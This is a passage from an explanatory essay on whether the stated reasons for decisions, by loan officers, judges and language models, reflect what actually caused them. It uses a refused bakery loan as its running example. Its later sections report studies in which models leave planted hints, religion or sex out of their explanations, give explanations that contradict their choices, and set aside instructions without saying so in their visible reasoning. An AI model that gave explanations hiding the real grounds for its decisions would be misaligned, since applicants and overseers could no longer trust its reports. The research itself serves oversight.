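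The same three researchers and one of the original authors later simplified the rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can check one of Alice's supporting claims at random. If she says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her when no majority does, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must not support her, so each random check has at least a 25% chance of exposing her. Eleven checks would catch her about 96% of the time. But if she claims the support of 50 papers out of 99, a single paper that doesn't support her is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to a single error.

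The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average. The new one still requires stability. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better on the same arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

How much this matters depends on the kind of decision. Whether a business is a fair credit risk usually depends on the combined weight of a lot of evidence, which suits these methods. A legal claim that fails if any one of five elements fails has a ρ of 5, which is manageable. A projection in which any of 300 lines could reverse the result has a ρ of 300, and a debate about it would be close to useless. As Buhl and colleagues explain, the prover-estimator method gives no answer when stability fails, which is safer than a wrong answer but leaves a loan applicant without a decision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the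 possibility of checking the mathematical parts of an argument with software and using debate for the rest. An institution could likewise check its spreadsheets with software.

The baker is entitled to know what led to the refusal, and even a perfect debate would not establish that. A debate tests whether the refusal is correct and whether the case for it is coherent. A hundred copies could all cite low cash reserves, never contradict one another, and still be wrong about what led to the refusal.

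### Changing one fact

To find the causal reasons, the bank has to change the file. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that being able to do this makes discrimination easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person. A manager who passed over a woman may lie about why. Even an honest manager may not know, and can't reliably say what would have happened if the woman had been a man. Plaintiffs turn to statistics about many decisions, which may not prove discrimination in their own case. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia showed that death sentences there were more common when the defendant was Black and the victim white, but the US Supreme Court required proof of discrimination in his own case. With an algorithm, an investigator can change a characteristic such as race or sex in the applicant's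 own file and run the decision again.

Suppose the bank runs the bakery's file 100 times, to allow for chance variation, and gets 41 approvals. It then changes the address to one in a richer district, leaves everything else alone, and gets 62 approvals in 100 runs. The estimated effect of the address is 21 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such an estimate would typically vary by chance, is √[(0.41 × 0.59 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 100], or about 7 points. The estimate is about three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A rough 95% range for the true effect is 7 to 35 points.

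With only ten runs of each version, the standard error would be 22 points and the same result would mean almost nothing. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 5 points, the bank would need roughly 1,500 runs of each version. That many runs would be absurd with loan officers, but may be quite affordable with a short file and a cheap model.

The result also describes a tendency. The baker's refusal was one run, and the model refused 38 times in 100 even with the better address, so nobody can say for certain that her address caused her refusal. It clearly lowered her chances, though, and most people who suspect a human official can never show that much.

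Testing many facts can produce false alarms and miss real causes. If the bank tests 20 facts that have no effect, using the usual threshold that lets through one false alarm in 20, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It should rerun the test for any surprising result before putting that result in a notice. If thin reserves and unstable revenue are each enough to sink the application, correcting either one alone changes nothing, and the bank would wrongly conclude that neither matters. To find the effect, it would have to correct both together, and there are 190 possible pairs among 20 facts.

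Kleinberg and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the system is fixed, stored and open to experiment, and they want the law to require companies to keep the necessary records. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They were also writing about prediction rules that take a list of separate characteristics, where it is easy to change just one. Changing the bakery's address is harder, because it also appears on the tax returns and every bank statement, and the letter about the roadworks describes the street. If the bank changes only some of these, the file will contradict itself, and the model may still respond to the old district through a clue the bank missed. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that a system that never sees race can still rely on something correlated with it. A null result for one fact therefore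 doesn't rule out an effect from other facts correlated with it.

The claim holds for language models, but less neatly, because someone has to decide what counts as the same application with a different address, and two careful people could edit the file differently.

### Five copies on a panel

If one decider is unreliable, an institution can ask several and go with the majority. If five deciders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least three will be right about 94% of the time, and a larger panel would do better.

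Now suppose that 10% of the files mislead every decider. Each of the five is still right 80% of the time overall, which means about 89% of the time on the other files. The majority is right on almost 99% of those other files, but they make up only 90% of the total, so the panel's overall accuracy is about 89%. It can't exceed 90%, no matter how many members the bank adds.

An improvement from 80% to 89% is still worth having. The greater danger is in how the bank reads the votes.

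| | Independent mistakes | All wrong together in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One decider is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority of five is right | 94% | 89% |
| A 4–1 majority is right | 98% | 99.8% |
| A unanimous panel is right | 99.9% | 83% |

When panel members make the same mistakes, a unanimous panel is less trustworthy than a divided one, because a single dissent shows that the file isn't one that every member gets wrong. Real panels won't follow such a simple pattern, but a manager who accepts every 5–0 vote without review could be accepting most of the panel's errors.

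Five runs of one model are an especially weak panel, because voting only strengthens the model's existing leaning on that file. Suppose the bakery deserved its loan, but a single run approves it only 41% of the time. A majority of five runs would approve it about 33% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs about 3% of the time. Adding runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct the model's misreading of the file. Different models or human colleagues may be more independent, though only tests can show how much.

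### Keeping the answer one likes

A judge whose ruling "won't write" may have to reconsider it, but a bank employee whose language model fails to justify a decision can run the model again. Suppose the employee has already decided to refuse the bakery, and the case for refusal is so weak that only 5% of the model's attempts produce an acceptable rationale. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the employee will get at least one usable memo about 92% of the time. Fourteen attempts are enough for better-than-even odds. Rerunning the model can also get someone the decision they want. If the model approves the bakery in 41% of runs, a friend of the baker's at the bank has a 93% chance of getting at least one approval in five runs.

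A memo picked from 50 attempts is much weaker evidence than a memo from a single attempt, though the two look the same in the file. Suppose that the model produces an acceptable rationale in 60% of attempts when a refusal is sound and in 5% when it isn't. If the employee ran the model once, an acceptable memo is 12 times as likely with a sound refusal as with an unsound one. But if the employee ran it 50 times and kept the best memo, an acceptable one was practically certain with a sound refusal and 92% likely with an unsound one. A reviewer who sees only the chosen memo therefore learns almost nothing from its quality, while one who sees all 50, of which three are acceptable, has strong evidence that the refusal was unsound.

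For this reason the bank needs a record of every run, including the ones it threw away. The record should contain the exact input, the model version, the settings, the full output and the name of whoever asked for the run.

The baker's lawyer should have to keep one too. A lawyer who questions 50 copies has the same 92% chance of finding an embarrassing answer that the model gives 5% of the time. Someone testing the effect of the address could keep rewording the file until a difference appeared or disappeared. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how Netflix guarded against this kind of selection in its public contest to predict film ratings. Netflix judged the entries on data it had withheld from competitors, who could otherwise have kept trying formulas until one happened to fit.

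A log of runs on the bank's system doesn't include runs made elsewhere. An employee could paste the bakery's file into a personal account, try different wordings until one gave the desired answer, and then run that wording once on the bank's system. The bank can limit this by fixing the wording in advance, declaring that the first run counts, and requiring a written reason for any further run. The baker would then also know which decision she was appealing.

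## Experiments on human deciders

A bank that logged every run of its model and counted only the first would hold the model to a stricter standard than it sets for its loan officers. Whether that is fair depends partly on how well people do under the older practices. Psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments on most of these. People do worse in the tests than courts and banks tend to assume, though better than the most famous studies suggest.

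### Do people know why they decided?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

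In a more informative study of theirs, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters had varied five facts in the file, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader was going to meet her. The readers rated her and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. People who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence a reader. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders were about as inaccurate.

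Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about what influences people. An explanation can therefore be correct even if the person giving it has no special insight into their decision. They proposed counting a report as evidence of self-awareness only when it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, which is a sensible test for any decider.

Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics complained that the article never defined the processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant study found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute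 with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of a polarised field. Ericsson and Simon put more trust in people who think aloud while working than in people who explain themselves afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time. On either view, a loan officer who reconstructs her reasons in week four is likely to drift towards the reasons that loan officers usually give.

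Experimenters can even get people to explain a choice they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. In three of each person's 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%), or at most 26% if later reports are included. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave their original reason for choosing the other face, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they had been handed.

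Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. In later experiments with jams and teas, people similarly caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to investments and pensions.

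Choosing a face takes seconds and has no consequences. A loan officer who had studied a file for an hour might well notice if someone changed her approval to a refusal. But the manager can't rely on confidence and detail to tell a true explanation from a false one, because the participants showed both when explaining choices they had never made.

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, or pairs of films, that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. They then said how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes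 and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for inferring the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. However, about half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the average correlation was still at least 0.75 without them. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and all the attributes were labeled on the screen.

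The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to, because Morris and colleagues asked about factors that people were openly weighing, while Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that nobody would think of as a reason. The loan officer can probably report that cash reserves mattered more to her than years in business. She is likely to be much less reliable about whether the baker's accent influenced her, which is what a discrimination claim would depend on.

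### What judges leave out of their opinions

Judges have more training and more time than shoppers, and they know that others will read their reasons. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. For some judges the defendant was regretful and conciliatory, and for others he was a hateful nationalist, a difference with no legal bearing on guilt. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two groups. The judges' written reasons discussed policy and an earlier case but never mentioned the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn found no sign that the earlier case had affected the outcome.

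Later experiments haven't found an effect that large, and the first study, which was small, probably exaggerated the problem. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries and found a nine-point gap between the defendants. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, registered their analysis in advance, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case, and found no evidence that sympathy mattered. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, find many improper influences on judges across the research but still rate judges excellent decision-makers overall.

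The mismatch between reasons and causes has held up better. In the seven-country experiment, the researchers gave some judges a precedent that supported the conviction and others one that strongly supported reversing it, a disguised version of the real decision on the same facts. The share upholding the conviction differed by only six points. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was 11 points, which could still be chance. A citation in an opinion is therefore weak evidence that the cited case changed the result, at least where the law is unsettled. (Courts plainly do obey a clear ruling from above, as Spamann and colleagues acknowledge.)

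The Chinese judges in the project showed the opposite mismatch. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions other than a small set of official Guiding Cases. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports that 48 Chinese judges spent 13% of their time reading the precedent and 4% reading the statute. Of those given the precedent that strongly favoured the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the other two. Only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent. The others presumably remembered reading it and left it out to follow the citation rules, so this isn't confabulation.

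Judicial opinions can also omit improper influences on the decision. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found through experiments that Chinese judges could be swayed by improper factors and then use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. A reader of the opinion usually can't tell whether the judge hid the real reason or never knew it.

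### Answering for a decision

Even inaccurate reasons may be worth requiring if writing them leads to better decisions. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) found that Chinese judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by biasing information than judges who went straight to a decision. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so much of the benefit may come from slowing down. In a third study, the judges delegated the writing, much as judges elsewhere leave drafts to their clerks, and this reinforced their biases. The same could happen to the bank employee who skims the model's memo, because the model has done the writing that might have made her think.

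Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in "Accounting for the Effects of Accountability" (1999). In most of the experiments, researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their judgements to someone and told others that their answers were confidential. Lerner and Tetlock found that only certain kinds of accountability made people think harder and more self-critically. People had to know, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it. The audience had to be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for an explanation, and people had to be unaware of which answer it wanted.

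An experiment that Tetlock published with Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger in 1989 shows why these conditions matter. Participants gave their opinions on political questions and wrote down their thoughts. Those who expected to justify themselves to someone whose politics they knew shifted their opinions towards that person's. Those who didn't know the listener's politics considered more objections and gave more complex answers. But if participants committed to an opinion before listing their thoughts, accountability made them more rigid, and they spent their effort defending what they had said.

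A loan officer who learns about the baker's complaint three weeks after refusing her a loan is in this last position. When her manager questions her, she will probably defend the refusal better but not reconsider it. She would have been more careful if, when she opened the file, she had known that someone would check her reasoning but not known that her manager wanted fewer loans to small shops.

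What she has to answer for also matters. *Process accountability* means others will judge how she decided, and *outcome accountability* means they will judge how the decision turned out. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students put marketing money into a product, learned that it was doing badly and decided how much more to spend. Those who expected to be judged on their decision process were less inclined to keep funding the product than those who expected to be judged on the results. People who will be judged on results have a reason to hope that one more payment will rescue them. A bank that punishes officers for every default, without asking whether the loan was reasonable when they made it, can expect similar behaviour.

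More effort doesn't always help, either. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use everything in the file. In most of this research, students briefly explained themselves to a stranger, which is mild accountability compared with a lawsuit. The findings on timing are still the most useful for institutions, since it costs a bank very little to tell officers about a review before they decide.

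### Cross-examining honest witnesses

In a 2003 experiment, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne tested how cross-examination, which lawyers often defend as the best way to expose a false account, affects a true one. Children aged five and six visited a police station and later answered questions about the visit. About eight months after the visit, an interviewer questioned them again as a defence lawyer would, challenging their answers and trying to get them to change their minds. Some 85% of the children changed at least one answer, about a third changed all of them, and they gave up correct answers as readily as incorrect ones.

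If a child abandons true and false answers equally often, a jury can learn nothing about whether an answer was false from her abandoning it.

Nine- and ten-year-olds did better in a second study, published in 2006. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed more than 40% of their right answers, and their overall accuracy fell. This can easily happen when most of the original answers are correct. Suppose a witness answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. If questioning makes her change 40% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones, on average she loses 3.2 correct answers and gains 1.2, so her score drops from eight to six.

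Cross-examination also led adults to alter accurate parts of their accounts when Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) questioned them about a filmed theft they had watched four weeks earlier. Other experiments comparing age groups have found that adults resist better than children but still give way on some correct answers. Zajac and her colleagues found that a short practice session with feedback made children less likely to give way.

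These studies test one part of what lawyers do. The interviewers tried to get witnesses to change their answers, whether or not the answers were true, often by asking leading or complicated questions and suggesting that the witness might be mistaken. They didn't confront witnesses with documents that contradicted them. The baker's lawyer can do better by showing the loan officer the florist's approved file. The officer may then have to admit that cash reserves weren't the deciding factor, and the judge can check that answer against both files. If the lawyer just keeps asking "are you sure?", any doubts the officer eventually expresses are very weak evidence.

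### How much people disagree about the same case

An institution rarely sees how a different decider would have handled the same case. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. The organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, found that the committees disagreed on 43 of the papers, or 26%. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of its papers, so about 57% of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers by lottery would disagree on about 35% of them (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), only about nine percentage points more than the real committees did.

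The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Peer review had not become more arbitrary as the conference grew. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence reexamined the 2014 papers and found that reviewers' scores didn't predict later citations for accepted papers, but had some predictive value for rejected ones. Reviewers seem to be better at identifying weak papers than at ranking good ones.

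Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation of this kind *noise* in their 2021 book of that name. They describe an audit at an insurance company in which underwriters, who set the price of policies, independently priced the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700. They also describe a study from around 1980 in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average prison term was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average.

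Audits like these usually give people a short written summary, and underwriters or judges might agree more if they could ask questions. But the NeurIPS committees were making real decisions on complete papers, and they still disagreed on about a quarter of them. Another loan officer in the same office could quite possibly have approved the refused baker's loan.

People also disagree with themselves, and sometimes that is useful. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later, without warning, asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person when the second guess came immediately after the first, and about a third when it came three weeks later. The delay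 probably helps because people stay close to their first answer while they remember it.

That experiment tested estimates of known quantities, and a loan decision isn't such an estimate. Still, the result suggests that a manager with an hour to spare should give the bakery's file to a second officer before returning it to the first. If she has only one officer, she should wait a few weeks before returning the file.

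### Which practices find causes

Asking people for their reasons can reveal what caused a decision when the relevant factors are explicit and respectable and the question comes soon afterward. It works badly for the influences an applicant or a court would most want to uncover. Cross-examination can do better if the questioner has independent evidence, like the emails in the census case, but pressure alone makes honest people less accurate.

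The other practices mostly help in ways that don't depend on self-knowledge. Having to write reasons slows a decider down and leaves a text that an appeals court or a manager can compare with the file. A judge's opinion can serve both purposes even if it omits what actually swayed the judge. Accountability works mainly through what deciders expect to happen to them, so they have to know about it before they decide. Peer reviewers and second officers judge the case again for themselves, and their disagreements show how much the outcome depended on who got the file.

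Researchers found nearly all the causes described above by changing a fact at random and comparing groups of people. Asking shoppers did not reveal the effect of position. With human deciders, though, the method has the same limit as the statistics in *McCleskey*. The seven-country experiment included 299 judges but couldn't show whether the defendant's character had influenced any particular judge.

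## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Researchers can check a language model's stated reasons by changing the facts of a case and running the model again, which was impossible with the judges. They have done this with exam questions, loan applications, medical records and moral dilemmas. The stated reasons are informative about how a model decides, but they often leave out influences that a refused applicant would want to know about.

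### Planted hints

The basic test adds one step to a counterfactual re-run. A researcher deletes, say, the letter about the roadworks from the bakery's file and sees whether the decision changes. She then checks whether the model's explanation mentioned the letter. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the factors that changed the decision and leaves out those that didn't.

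Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they showed models several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A and gave step-by-step arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried something similar on reasoning models, which generate a chain of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options, and looked only at answers that the hint had changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The chains that left it out were longer on average, so a manager can't assume that a long chain of thought is complete.

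Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 openly downloadable models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also depends on the hint. In an earlier experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model therefore has no single rate of faithfulness. The measurement is also uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

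Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He attributes the gap to suppression, though a short answer to an exam question would leave out a lot anyway. Either way, the gap matters to a bank whose model provider hides the raw reasoning, because the bank may see only the less informative text. Work from late 2026, such as *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, still finds models that set their instructions aside without mentioning it in their visible reasoning.

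### One sentence in a loan application

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) moved the test from exam hints to decisions about hiring, university admissions and loans. For the loans, they had seven models act as a loan officer and approve or reject up to 2,500 synthetic applications. Another model read a few of the applications and proposed factors that might matter, such as the applicant's sex, religion or writing style. Software then produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and collected a decision and written reasoning for each.

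In one pair, the versions differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. The researchers counted a response as citing religion even if it brought religion up only to dismiss it.

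Either explanation would look fine in a bank's files. A reviewer could spot the problem only by comparing the two, and in ordinary lending there is only one.

The other effects were of similar size. Five of the seven models favoured women by between 1.5 and 2.8 points without citing sex. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones, so the tone of the baker's letter could have counted against her. Every unmentioned effect of sex or ethnicity in the study favoured women or minorities. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in either direction, so this is no defence for a lender.

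Each version ran only once, so some of the flips happened by chance. Chance flips should go both ways equally often, which is why the researchers counted the surplus in one direction. Suppose that changing the religion flipped 192 applications to approval and 100 to rejection. The surplus of 92 is 3.7% of the 2,500 applications. It shows that religion affected some decisions, but not which ones.

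To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour certain factors secretly, and the method detected 34 of the 40 biases they had planted this way. The method can find only factors that a person or a model has proposed for testing. The researchers also discarded 42% of the proposed factors because the edits used to test them changed something else.

### Predicting the next decision

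Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models follow them less often, and a hint that doesn't change a model's answer can't show that the model left a real reason out of its explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will decide in a similar case, much as managers use a loan officer's note to predict how the officer will decide similar applications.

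The experiment tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles and explained its answers. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave and whether a bank's marketing would succeed. For each profile, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Most of these were real records, which avoids the medically absurd patients that editing profiles can produce.

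The researchers then gave the first profile, the first answer and the new profile to a second model, the predictor, which guessed how the original model would answer for the new profile. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets.

They scored the explanations by *normalized simulatability gain*:

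gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the predictor less accurate. Dividing by the initial error rate makes scores comparable when initial accuracy differs, since a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can improve by only five percentage points.

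All 18 models scored above zero, from 0.11 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.37 for one of the Gemma models. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 0.35 of the possible improvement. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models, and more reasoning before the answer helped very little.

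The gain varied widely by subject. It was 0.43 for diabetes diagnoses and 0.06 for moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations were so misleading that it scored −0.30. Explanations also helped stronger predictors less. The weakest predictor improved by about 12 percentage points and the strongest by about five, because the strongest could already guess most of the answers.

Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and between 6% and 9% for most of the leading models. Some of these cases must be due to chance variation in the model's own answers, but one is hard to explain that way. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive straight on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It chose to drive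 on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved, so the men died in both versions. Under its stated principle, it should have driven on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

### Does it have to be the model's own explanation?

A plausible explanation from anyone might help the predictor by supplying context for the first answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This is close to the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people.

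| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

The models pass narrowly. In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than an outsider's did, even when the outsider was the stronger model, but the outsiders' explanations still supplied between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of what a predictor learns from the bakery memo could probably have come from any capable model writing about a bakery with thin reserves. The small remainder suggests that models have some access to their own workings. It can't all come from private reasoning text, since the Gemma models generate none and still had an advantage.

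Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found no such advantage when they asked models to predict their own conduct in general. They measured how often models gave in to pushback, misused a tool or lied under pressure, then compared these rates with the models' predictions. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves did just as well, at 0.28. The two studies are compatible, because explaining a decision about a file still in the context is much easier than forecasting one's behaviour in situations that haven't come up.

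Neither study would reveal much about small influences. Suppose an applicant's sex alone changes a model's decision in three cases out of 100, and the explanations never mention it. A predictor that assumes sex is irrelevant will be right 97% of the time. In the income task, Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations were more common when the two profiles differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. That is good news about explanations in general, but effects as small as those in the loan experiment would hardly show up in a measure of average predictability. A lender could therefore be breaking the law with a model whose explanations scored very well.

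### Reports that follow the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. It tested whether a model's reports about itself stay the same when only the surrounding language changes. Four leading models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new complaint, and at each step they rated the unpleasantness of their state from 1 to 7. They could use a tool that did nothing useful, although its description promised to clear away "processing strain" and restore a neutral state. After they used it, the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, even though the task was still impossible. A useless tool with a neutral description had less effect. In two of the four models, the drop persisted even when the instructions told them to ignore such language and report only on the task.

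These ratings weren't reasons for a decision, so they don't contradict Mayne and colleagues. Szeider also allows that the wording might change some real internal state, in which case the ratings would be accurate but still useless as a measure of progress on the task. Similarly, when a manager asks the model how sure it was about the bakery, the answer may depend more on how she phrases the question than on the strength of the case.

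Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, lets researchers compare a model's account with its process more directly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, then adding the tens. This explanation justified the answer but didn't describe how the model had calculated it.

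A model could be wrong about how it does arithmetic and still be right about which facts in the baker's file counted. The experiment is still worrying because the model's wrong explanation seems to have come from the many descriptions of carrying the one in textbooks and on websites. Those sources also contain many sensible reasons for refusing small businesses credit, so a model could give the baker one of those reasons even if it played no part in the decision.

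### Training models to report better

Researchers can find the correct answer to the question "would your decision have been different without this?" by running the model again without it. They can generate as many of these answers as they like, and several groups have used them for training.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". They trained a copy of it to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The trained copy was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model, which hardly ever predicted a change. A different model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B was right only 58.1% of the time, so the copy probably drew on something in its own workings that the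 other model lacked. The experiment covered only one type of hint on one type of question.

This kind of training also changes the model's behaviour, so the model might learn to explain how it used to behave rather than how it behaves now. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this need not happen. They trained models on explanations of their original behaviour, with a penalty that kept the behaviour from changing too much. The behaviour still changed slightly, and the explanations changed with it. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for verdicts on people who had posted their quarrels on Reddit, and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better in all three tasks.

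The researchers also taught a model answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. The model then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers 90.5% of the time for those questions and 79.8% of the time for nonsense questions it had never seen. The skill generalised to new questions, but these had the same format and type of hint. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of task, and they leave open whether the skill would carry over between domains.

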